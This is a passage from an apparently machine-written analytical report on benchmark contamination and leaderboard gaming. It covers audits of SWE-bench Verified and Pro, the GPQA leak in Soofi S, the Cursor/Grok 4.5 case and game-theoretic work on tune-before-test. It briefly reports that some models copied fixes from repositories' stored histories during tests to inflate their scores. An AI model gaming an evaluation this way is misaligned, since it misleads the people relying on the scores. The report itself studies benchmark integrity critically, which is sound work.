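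The differences between models are more informative than the average drop. Harder tasks alone should not have made Gemini 3 Flash lose 20 points more than Kimi K2 Thinking. Contamination could explain this, but so could a scaffold that suits one model better than another, and some large differences are likely among eight models. The comparison is consistent with inflated scores on Verified but does not show how large any inflation is.

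Benchmarks can also avoid leaked fixes by using code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on code licensed from private companies, whose tasks include correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 38.8% of its attempts in September 2026, when leading models were scoring over 95% on Verified. But the test has only ten tasks, and they may well be harder than fixing a typical bug in an open-source library.

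### The recommended replacement

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes its tasks as harder and strictly protected against contamination. Leading models such as GPT-5 solved 23% of the tasks, compared with over 70% on Verified.

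OpenAI also questioned the models about SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model reproduced a complete gold patch. This suggests that Pro is less contaminated, but its fixes usually span several files, so they are harder to reproduce in full even for a model trained on them.

A day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned developers not to follow it. Its author had used Claude to help check 100 random tasks from Pro and found that many tests hardly examined the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply one. Another task came from a project that had confused "is one of" with "is not one of". The tests preserve the mistake, so a correct solution fails. A commenter later reported checking the whole set and finding 15%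 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

By July, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

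Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions lower scores by causing good solutions to fail, whereas tests with low coverage raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. By the engineers' count, about 180 tasks had flaws that should make them harder. The best model solved about 587 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of these. As with Verified, it may have memorized the fixes or guessed correctly.

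When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it had already attached a note to the model's Pro score saying that laboratories had seen "evidence of memorization", Ganhotra reports. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, covering both Pro and Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories during the test. Such copying inflates a score as effectively as contamination, but better control of the test environment can prevent it.

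### An auditor with a model in the race

OpenAI's retraction came shortly after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, overtook OpenAI on Pro. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) asks in its headline whether this was a double standard, and quotes an internet user who complained that OpenAI was changing the exam paper because it could not bear to lose.

The suspicion is reasonable, but only the timing supports it. An outsider had described the same kinds of flaw in Pro in February, when OpenAI was still promoting it. The engineers' part of the audit alone required 1,430 reviews, which OpenAI is unlikely to have organised in response to one rival's result. In the February audit, OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and disowned a benchmark it had built. On Vals AI's figures, GPT-5.2 was 2.4 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on Verified, so a critic could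 have questioned the timing of that audit as well.

Even in an honest audit, a competitor makes choices that can favour it, such as which benchmark to examine, when to publish and what to recommend instead. In February, OpenAI also selected the tasks to audit by looking at the failures of its own model, o3. If some tests wrongly reject solutions typical of one developer's models, an audit that starts from those models' failures will find such tests more easily than tests that are unfair to other models. Nobody has shown that this happened with o3.

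If outsiders knew which tasks the auditors had rejected, they could check for such a bias by recalculating every model's score without those tasks and seeing whether OpenAI's rank improved. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, for either benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved 391 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Without the 82 flawed tasks, its score could be anything from 74%, if it solved all 82, to 94%, if it solved none of them.

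### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In an article accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM* and posted in November 2026, Ganhotra proposes a general rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to publish certain information with it:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- which unstated details, such as function names, the tests require
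- what the benchmark's designers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

For Verified, buyers would have learned about tasks like the pylint one from the second item, and the last item would have replaced the range of 74% to 94% with a single figure. The rule would also make a competitor's audit less of a problem, because rivals could check the audit's verdicts task by task. Nobody would have to prove that a developer had cheated, which is useful because most contamination probably comes from ordinary copies of public code.

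Reviewing the tasks costs money, and both of OpenAI's audits needed several engineers for each task. Publishing the details that hidden tests require also lets developers train on those details. A benchmark's designers could avoid this problem by putting the details into the task descriptions, as SWE-rebench now does for some tasks, though this leaves less for the model to work out.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks, which have become more common in launch announcements. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, promotes its models with scores on its own CursorBench. OpenAI recommends privately written tests as a defence against contamination,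 and they keep the questions off the public web. But when the same company writes the test and trains the model, outsiders have to trust it to keep the test out of training.

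## Two models of July 2026: rephrased test questions and a leaked codebase

In July 2026, Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its codebase had got into the training data of a model it had scored on CursorBench. The same month, an outside researcher found rephrased test questions in the training data of a German language model. Both leaks were apparently accidents. The public learned of them only because Cursor had attached a note to its score and the German team had published its data.

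### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

The German model, Soofi S, comes from a consortium of research institutes and companies with funding from the federal economics ministry. The consortium calls it "sovereign" because it trained the model in Munich, on German infrastructure and under European data-protection rules. Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion of them for each token. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes its training in unusual detail, listing the datasets in a mix of about 27 trillion tokens and how many times the team went through each.

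One of these datasets is AIML-TUDA/QA-base. Elie Bakouch, a machine-learning researcher, found that it contained lightly rephrased questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and that the team had trained Soofi S on it for ten passes.

The team had meant QA-base to contain only paraphrases of the official training questions of 25 benchmarks, in English and German, which is training on the test task. In its reply to Bakouch, the team said it had followed NVIDIA's datasets in paraphrasing benchmark data and would remove the GPQA results. The report also cites Olmo 3's mid-training data as a precedent. Both are fair precedents for paraphrasing training questions, but they do not excuse paraphrasing test questions.

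The mistake happened because the team's software chose files by label. Benchmark files on Hugging Face usually come in parts called "train", "validation" and "test". GPQA has no practice questions, so its only part is the test itself, which has the site's default label, "train". The software therefore treated the test as practice material. An audit found the same error with three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The team had not reported scores on those three, but it named them so that nobody would mistake a high score by Soofi S on them for ability.

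Droste and colleagues accept that they were responsible for checking the label. The case lies somewhere between accident and neglect, because the label was misleading but the team also trained on material derived from benchmarks without first comparing it with the tests it planned to report.

### Why nobody noticed during training

QA-base supplied about 3.3 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training, known as annealing. In this phase the developer uses its best data and gradually lowers the learning rate. The team tracked benchmark scores throughout and would have investigated a sudden jump, but the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually, from 32.3% to 43.4%. Other scores rose by comparable amounts over the same period: 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9.0 on the science subjects of MMLU.

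The leak can therefore account for at most 11.1 points, and probably less, since the model was also getting better at science. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of around 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model, scored 33.8% on the English original and 37.4% on the German translation, which suggests how much these scores vary for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A slow rise of a few points would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

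The timing probably made the leak more harmful. After the main annealing, the team trained the model for another 62,590 steps on the same mix at a constant, very low learning rate, then evaluated it. With a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, only about 6% of an earlier update's direct contribution would disappear over those steps. The model was also still training on the rephrased questions, so it had little opportunity to forget them before the test.

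The original report had instead attributed the improvement in score over Nemotron 3 Nano mainly to the annealing phase's emphasis on reasoning. Other developers might have copied that phase's data mix in the hope of a similar gain.

### How a text search works and what it misses

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To search training data for a test question, a program removes the punctuation, lists every run of n words in the question and looks for each run in the data:

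overlap = (runs of the question found in the training text) / (all runs in the question)

A test might ask, "A sealed flask holds two moles of an ideal gas at 300 kelvin. What is the average kinetic energy per molecule?" This invented question has 21 words and so contains nine runs of 13 words, the length GPT-3's developers used. A web page that quotes the question in full contains all nine, so the program flags it.

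A rephrased version might read: "Two moles of an ideal gas are in a closed container at 300 kelvin. Find the mean kinetic energy of each molecule." A student who had practised on this version would know the answer to the original. But the longest run of words they share, "two moles of an ideal gas", is only six words long, so the overlap at 13 words is zero.

A shorter run makes the search more sensitive. The two versions share two of the original's 17 five-word runs. But a search that flags any shared five-word run will also flag the many textbook pages that mention two moles of an ideal gas, and the developer would lose good training data. A German translation shares no run of useful length with the English question, and QA-base contained machine-translated GPQA questions as well as English ones.

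Researchers had known of this weakness for years. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reworded test questions. Its MMLU score rose from about 55% to about 86%, roughly level with GPT-4, and a standard text search found no contamination. Soofi S gained far less from its leak because the rephrased questions were a tiny part of a very large training run, whereas the 2023 experiment concentrated on them.

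Yang and colleagues proposed a stronger check. A program finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judges whether any of them is a rephrasing of it. This catches many paraphrases, but it takes a lot of compute to run on trillions of tokens.

The Soofi team now checks each dataset against a list, based on the original publications, of the parts meant for training. It also searches its final training mix for n-gram overlap with every test it plans to report. The first check would have prevented this leak, but the second might well have missed it because the final mix contained only the paraphrases. Searching before the paraphrasing would have been more useful, since the input was then the GPQA test itself and an ordinary search would have matched every question.

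### How much of the lead came from GPQA

The Soofi team adopted Nemotron 3 Nano's architecture unchanged so that comparing the two models would show the effect of the team's training data. The launch report included a "Capability Index", calculated by dividing a model's score in each of five groups by the best score of any model in the comparison, then averaging the results. GPQA Diamond was one of the five groups, so Bakouch was right that it made up 20% of the index.

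He also calculated that GPQA accounted for about 70% of Soofi S's lead over Nemotron. The table repeats the calculation with the launch scores. In it, "code" is the average of HumanEval and MBPP, and the best score is the highest among five models: Soofi S, Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, Mistral's Ministral 3 14B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Group | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Best score | Share of the index lead, in points |
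|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.0 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 3.8 |
| English average | 70.1 | 68.3 | 74.6 | 0.5 |
| German average | 79.1 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 1.0 |
| Total lead | | | | 5.9 |

GPQA accounts for 3.8 points of the 5.9-point lead, or 66%. The English and German averages also included GPQA, so its full influence was slightly different, but Bakouch's figure is about right. Without the GPQA group, the lead would have been 2.5 points.

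GPQA counted for so much partly because its scores are low. The index gives its five groups equal weight but divides each score by the best score, so a point gained on the hardest test raises the index most. A point on GPQA, where the best score is only 50, adds 0.40 points to the index, while a point on GSM8K adds 0.23.

The consortium's corrected report, published by 24 July, drops GPQA for all 16 models and recalculates the averages. The English lead over Olmo 3 32B, the strongest rival with open training data, falls from 2.8 points to 1.5. The English lead over Nemotron falls from 1.8 points to 0.6, while the German lead rises from 4.2 to 4.6. The evidence that the team's data improved the model's German therefore still holds, but most of the apparent improvement in English disappears. The team says the order of the models is unchanged.

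Dropping a leaked test for every model is procedurally fair, but it can still favour the model that had the leak. Qwen3.5 was well ahead on GPQA, at 50.0%, and on the launch scores it leads the five-group index by 97.6 to Soofi S's 95.4. Without the GPQA group, Soofi S would lead by 97.6 to 96.9. If the team had instead kept GPQA and used Soofi S's score from before the annealing phase, 32.3%, Soofi S would have stayed second with 91.0.

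The launch report had also given results on a "held-out" group of tests, on which Soofi S beat Nemotron by 6.7 points in English. Such a group is meant to show that a model's gains extend beyond the tests its developers had in mind. This one included GPQA, and the team has withdrawn it.

Some doubt remains about the programming scores. Soofi S beat Nemotron by 1.6 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP, but trailed it by 7.1 on LBPP, a newer programming test whose designers took precautions against contamination. Training on material similar to MBPP could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because LBPP has only about 160 problems and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points.

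Tests by the AI company Ellamind are more reassuring. They used questions the company had kept private, and they confirmed the results, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). But Ellamind belongs to the consortium and its staff worked on the model's evaluation, so the tests were not independent. The team has also released about 152,000 individual results, which outsiders can examine.

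### Grok 4.5 and Cursor's own code

The second leak concerned a private benchmark, CursorBench. When Cursor published a score for xAI's Grok 4.5, it explained in a note that the model's training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, and that this had helped the model on the benchmark. Critics objected that Cursor should not have published the score at all.

How much a snapshot helps depends on its date. A snapshot taken after the work on which a task is based may contain the solution. An earlier one contains only the code that the model has to change, which every model can read during the test. Even then, a model trained on the codebase has an advantage, because it may already have learned where things are and which conventions the engineers follow, while other models have to work this out during the test.

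Cursor's critics have a good argument, because people copy scores without the notes, as happened with Llama 4's Arena rank. Even for a reader who sees the note, a score with a known advantage of unknown size is not much use for choosing between models.

But if Cursor had left the score out, readers would not have learned of the leak and might have assumed that Cursor had not tested the model. xAI would also have avoided an awkward question about how another company's code had entered its training data. A third option is to publish the score with an estimate of the advantage.

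Such an estimate needs a group of tasks that the snapshot could not have helped with, such as tasks about parts of the product that Cursor wrote later. Suppose, using invented figures, that Grok solved 70% of the older tasks and 58% of the newer ones, while other models averaged 60% and 54%. Grok's score drops by 12 points and the others' average by 6, so the leak would have added about 6 points to Grok's score on the older tasks. This method would underestimate the effect if knowing the old code also helped with the newer tasks.

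In the Soofi case, anyone can download QA-base and compare it with GPQA. For CursorBench, outsiders have neither the tasks nor the training data, so they depend on Cursor's account for both the existence of the leak and its effect. That account is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own results. It also shows that a private benchmark can still be contaminated if the code behind its tasks reaches a developer by another route.

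### The openness penalty

Soofi S's makers lost a favourable result and received bad publicity because they had published their data, and Cursor received criticism because it had published a caveat. A developer with the same leak but closed data and no caveat would have risked much less. In the contamination game, publishing data makes a developer more likely to incur the penalty β for the same conduct.

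This also distorts public impressions of which developers contaminate their training data. Suppose that one model in five has a leaked test in its training data, whether the data are open or closed, and that outsiders find 80% of the leaks in open data and 5% of those in closed data. The public would then hear of leaks in 16% of open models and 1% of closed ones. Someone who judged by news reports would think that open developers were 16 times as careless, although both groups had the same rate of leaks.

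Members of the consortium take a more positive view. Participants such as Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS see the incident as evidence that the open approach works, because the community could find the error only in public data, The Decoder reports. They are right about detection. The Decoder reported the correction less than two weeks after it reported the launch, and other developers can now avoid the same mistake with GPQA's label. But the team bears the embarrassment, and most of the benefits go to other people.

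The penalty was not severe in this case. Soofi S kept its place in the rankings, and bad publicity does less harm to a public research project than to a company that is raising money. The project's funders may even value openness for its own sake. A commercial developer has less reason to be this open, since it could avoid the whole episode by publishing only the model's weights.

Critics can make the penalty for disclosing a leak larger or smaller. If they treat a disclosed leak as worse than an unexplained score, developers have a reason not to look for leaks. If critics instead asked every developer how it searched for leaks, and discounted the scores of those that didn't answer, they would put more of the pressure on closed developers. Readers could apply this rule without waiting for a regulator or a leaderboard to impose it.

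### How many tests it takes to reach the top

One leaked test accounted for most of Soofi S's lead over Nemotron on the index. Whether a single test can also put a model in first place depends on how the ranking combines its tests. Gordienko and colleagues study this question using the theory of elections. They treat each dataset as a voter that ranks the models, and the leaderboard as the rule that turns the votes into a result. Training on a dataset is then like bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher.

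Election theory offers no perfect defence, because a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that with three or more candidates, every rule in a broad class can be manipulated unless a single voter decides the result. Gordienko and colleagues therefore ask how much effort manipulation takes. They assume that training on a dataset takes the same effort however far the model rises on it. A developer that trains on a dataset might then as well aim for first place on it, so the total effort depends only on the number of datasets.

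Besides average scores and win rates, they tried two other rules on BIG-Bench Hard, ranking models by their median score or by which model beats each rival on most tasks. Both were slightly easier to manipulate than average scores, since the typical model needs to train on 12 of the 24 tasks instead of 13. Ignoring the size of a win therefore doesn't guarantee that a rule is hard to manipulate. To win by majority, a model needs to come first on only about half of the tasks, and its results on the rest do not matter. Under win rates, every task on which it does badly lowers its win rate.

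For example, Nemotron's launch scores place it fourth on the index among the five models in the Soofi comparison. Suppose NVIDIA had trained it on GPQA questions until it scored 55% instead of 33.8%, and nothing else changed. The table shows how this would affect the index and the win rate. A model's win rate is the share of the other four models it beats, averaged over the five groups, with a tie counting as half a win.

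| Model | Index at launch | Index after the leak | Win rate at launch | Win rate after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 97.6 | 95.7 | 75% | 70% |
| Soofi S | 95.4 | 93.9 | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90.4 | 88.9 | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.6 | 96.1 | 35% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.5 | 87.2 | 32.5% | 27.5% |

On the index, one leaked test would move Nemotron from fourth place to first. Its own result would rise, and every other model's would fall because the best score on GPQA would be 55 instead of 50. Under win rates, the same leak would leave Nemotron third. To rank first, it would also have to come first on the German average, which combines many tests, and it would then lead Qwen3.5 by 75% to 65%. The example assumes a much stronger leak than the one in Soofi S, which added at most 11 points and left that model behind Qwen3.5 on GPQA.

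Win rates have weaknesses too, such as counting a tiny difference as much as a large one. On the English average, Soofi S scored 70.1 and both Gemma and Ministral scored 70.3, so Soofi S lost two of its four comparisons by 0.2 points.

Win rates also depend on which other models take part. If two more models with the same scores as Nemotron had joined the comparison at launch, Soofi S would have overtaken Qwen3.5 for first place. Soofi S beats Nemotron in four of the five groups and Qwen3.5 beats it in only three, so each copy gives Soofi S one more win than it gives Qwen3.5. A leaderboard that adopts win rates to make leaked tests less valuable must therefore also control who may enter models and how many they may enter.

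## Tune-before-test: a rule meant to remove the incentive

Changing how a leaderboard combines scores can make a leaked test less valuable, but developers would still gain from legitimately preparing their models for popular benchmarks. Tune-before-test, a rule proposed by Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is meant to remove this advantage. The evaluator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it, so a developer that has already prepared its model gains little over one that has not. Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine.

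### How equal training shrinks the gaps

The group's first evidence concerns 56 base models, which are models without instruction tuning. In late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that may amount to training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore compared models from before and after November 2023, using the formula

accuracy = a × max(0, log C − c₀) + dN + r

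C is pre-training compute, c₀ is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so d is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same pre-training compute.

The team then trained all the models on the same material and estimated the lead again. The material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning for GSM8K. The table shows the gaps between newer and older models in percentage points. None of the gaps below 1.5 points is statistically significant.

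| Benchmark and format | Gap as released | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | not reported |
| ARC-Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | not reported |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

In the cloze format, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in this format, but they led by more than 11 points when the options were listed. On MMLU, switching to cloze reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they would probably have led in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that these models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice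 questions and not necessarily more knowledgeable.

To check that equal training cancels the advantage of earlier preparation, the team trained some older models on the test task and left others alone. The prepared models led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. When both groups then received the same further training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

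The adjustment also shrank the improvement since November 2023, for a given amount of computing power, about sixfold on MMLU and fivefold on GSM8K. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of open models, but after the adjustment all three improved with computing power along much the same curve. The scale at which abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models also depends on preparation. Older models did little better than guessing on MMLU until pre-training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, but after training on 64,000 examples they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰.

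The lead that tuning removes had some value, since people who use a model as released benefit when it handles question formats better. But most users of base models adapt them first, and the adjusted score is a better guide for those users. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

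### Rankings that agree with one another

If preparation distorts rankings, removing it should make different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using another name for the same rule. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 tuned models, and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ:

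τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order. Equal training raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

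The scores also came closer to measuring a single quantity. One weighted combination of the 24 scores accounted for 70% of the variation between models before the training and 86% afterwards (93% among Qwen models alone). Models with more pre-training compute tended to score higher on this combination. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a model's potential, a capability that benchmarks are meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

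Equal training might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To test this, the team measured how well each model predicted fresh text from 2025 before any tuning. For base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the post-tuning benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78), so tuning seems to reveal a difference that already existed. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

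The selection of benchmarks and models probably made the rankings agree more. The team left out six benchmarks on which training had gone wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings are more likely to agree when models differ so much in size. Leaderboard users care most about the few strongest models, which are much closer together, and the study included none of that class.

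### A contest for rank

These studies correct the scores of existing models. Under a permanent rule, developers would know in advance that the evaluator would tune their models, and might respond by preparing them even more. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes this response as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others react to it.

The benchmark's designer moves first and announces an amount of tuning, Δ, that every model will receive. An ordinary leaderboard has Δ = 0. Each of n developers then chooses an amount of extra benchmark-specific training, e_i, without seeing the others' choices. The developers know the latent capability θ_i of every model, but the designer does not. A model's score is v(θ_i, Δ + e_i), and its developer's payoff is

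u_i = R_rank − c(e_i)

R_rank is the reward for the model's place on the leaderboard, and a lower place never earns a larger reward. The cost of the extra training is c. Making no effort costs nothing, and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before, because good training data become harder to find. The designer wants the ranking to match the order of capability, with as little tuning as possible.

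*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives an example of such effort. It selected pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark training questions, after removing test items. Models trained towards the standard benchmarks got top scores on them but lost broader capabilities. This was not cheating, but a customer who relied on the scores would have chosen a less versatile model.

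Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about the score function:

- **C1.** With equal effort, a more capable model scores higher.
- **C2.** Effort never lowers a score, but each further unit helps less, and the score eventually levels off.
- **C3.** The extra effort that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

### Why developers cannot settle

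Chen and colleagues prove that if developers choose fixed amounts of effort, this game has only one candidate for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes any extra effort. Their proof first shows that an equilibrium must rank the models by capability. A shorter proof works if every unit of effort costs something, scores change smoothly with effort and ties go to the more capable model:

1. The developer in last place makes no effort. It cannot fall any further, so it would save money by stopping.
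2. A developer whose model scores strictly higher than the next one down makes no effort either. It could always do slightly less, keep its place and save money.
3. Any developer that does make an effort must therefore be exactly tied with the next one down. It wins the tie, so its model is more capable. By C1, the less capable model can have reached the same score only through even more effort. Its developer must then be tied with the next one down as well, and so on to the bottom. The developer in last place would be making an effort, which step 1 rules out.

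The remaining question is whether zero effort is stable. Let x_r(Δ) be the smallest effort that takes the model in place r past the one above it when nobody else makes any effort. Zero effort is an equilibrium exactly when

c(x_r(Δ)) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

for every place from second to last. If overtaking costs less than the difference in reward for even one of these places, that developer will overtake. Zero effort is then not an equilibrium, and since it was the only candidate, there is none. Developers do not need to check jumps of several places, because C3 and the rising cost of effort guarantee that a longer jump cannot pay if none of the single steps does.

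Suppose that two models would score 80 and 78 without extra effort, that each further point takes either developer 1 unit of effort, and that first place is worth 10 units more than second. The weaker model's developer puts in a little over 2 units to take the lead. The stronger model's developer puts in a little to take it back, and they keep overtaking each other until the stronger model reaches 88. Overtaking it would now take the weaker model's developer more than 10 units, so it stops making any extra effort. The stronger model's developer no longer needs its 8 units and stops too, which gives the other developer a reason to start again.

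In the Inria team's contamination game, by contrast, developers can settle at a stable level of contamination, because the reward grows smoothly with the difference between them instead of jumping when one overtakes another. The theorem in *Leaderboard Incentives* implies that flatter rewards reduce instability, since small differences between neighbouring places make overtaking less worthwhile, although one passage of the paper attributes the instability to flat rewards. Competition should be strongest where the reward drops sharply, such as just below first place if only the winner gets publicity.

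The theorem shows that no fixed set of efforts is stable when overtaking a rival takes little extra effort. It does not cover developers who choose their effort at random. Economists have found equilibria of that kind in similar contests, including auctions in which every bidder pays, so competition for rank could still follow a stable pattern.

### How much tuning is enough

Tuning makes overtaking harder because it moves every model to a flatter part of its learning curve. Under C3, x_r(Δ) never falls as Δ rises, so if a certain amount of tuning makes zero effort stable, any larger amount does too. The designer can therefore choose the smallest amount that works.

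To estimate the effect, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on Winogrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for capability and fitted a curve to each model's results:

logit(s) = α + β log(1 + e)

Here s is the score, rescaled so that 0 is the model's lowest attainable level and 1 is its highest, and logit(s) is log(s / (1 − s)). The number of training steps is e, with eight examples per step, and the coefficient β describes how quickly the model improves. Without tuning, 18 extra steps are enough for one of the models to overtake the next larger one. After all the models have been tuned for 3,000 steps, the same model would need 384,668 extra steps to do so.

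That figure comes from extending the curves to more than 100 times the measured range. Because the curves are nearly flat there, a small error in their shape would change the figure greatly. The team ran the same experiment on eight other benchmarks and found that the assumptions largely held, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, no amount of training let smaller models catch up with larger ones.

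The models are also unusually far apart in size, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real competitors will be closer in capability. Their formula shows why this matters. If two models improve at the same rate and have the same lowest and highest attainable scores, solving it for the effort needed to overtake gives

x(Δ) = x(0) × (1 + Δ)

With a starting value of 18 steps, 3,000 steps of tuning would raise the number needed to overtake to about 54,000, a seventh of the published figure. If the models were so close that one step was enough at the start, the number would rise to about 3,000. Tuning still multiplies the steps needed, but when the gap in capability is tiny, the total becomes large only if the evaluator does a great deal of tuning.

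How much tuning is enough also depends on the value of a higher rank. Chen and colleagues derive the approximate rule

Δ* ≈ (ρ / x(0))^γ

where ρ is the extra reward for the next place, expressed as the number of training steps it would pay for, and γ is the weaker model's rate of improvement divided by the stronger one's. For the pair of Winogrande models that is hardest to stabilise, they estimate x(0) at 13.7 steps and γ at 0.33. If the next place is worth 1,000 steps, about four steps of tuning are enough. The table extends this example to a much larger reward and to models that improve at the same rate.

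| Value of the next place, in training steps | Tuning needed with γ = 0.33 | Tuning needed with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 steps | 73 steps |
| 10 million | 86 steps | 730,000 steps |

A reward of 1,000 steps is very small, equivalent to training on only 8,000 short examples. The larger value is more realistic for a company that expects a high rank to bring in customers. With that larger reward, a little tuning is still enough if stronger models improve three times as fast as their closest rivals, but if they improve at the same rate, the evaluator would need more tuning than it could plausibly do. The case for a version of the rule that uses little tuning therefore depends on γ for closely matched models, which the Winogrande experiment did not measure.

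Even 384,668 training steps may not deter a large developer. They would require about 3.1 million examples, or some 150 million tokens at 50 tokens per example, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the training data for Soofi S. A large developer would have enough computing power for this, so the only deterrent would be the difficulty of obtaining enough good practice questions, and language models can now write those cheaply.

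### Memorised test items

Chen and colleagues' game is about training on the test task. They treat contamination as a separate problem and do not discuss whether their result extends to it. The argument here, which is not theirs, suggests that the rule offers little protection against contamination.

If "effort" means memorising the test items, then with enough of it weak and strong models alike approach full marks, and the score no longer reflects capability. This happened in Bordt and colleagues' experiments with leaked questions. The largest model began ten points ahead of the smallest but was one point behind after 144 exposures, contrary to C1. C3 failed too, because the smaller model needed about 20 more exposures than the larger one to reach 81%, but no more than the larger one to reach 95%. The comparison is rough because the two models had trained on different amounts of text.

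A stronger model can lead at every level of effort and still end up tied with a weaker one, because its lead shrinks to zero if both scores approach 100%. Chen and colleagues overlook this in one of the proofs in *Leaderboard Incentives*, where they argue that a model that leads at every level of effort must also lead when both models have reached their limits. Their claim that heavy tuning preserves the order of capability therefore also requires the models to level off at different scores. That assumption is reasonable when the models practise on other questions, but not when they memorise the test.

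In practice, the evaluator would tune the models on clean practice questions while a cheating developer memorised test items. The game adds these together as if they were the same kind of effort. To separate them, let m be the share of test items that a model has memorised and s its success rate on the rest:

score = m + (1 − m)s

A weaker model with a success rate of s₂ then overtakes an uncontaminated stronger one with a rate of s₁ if

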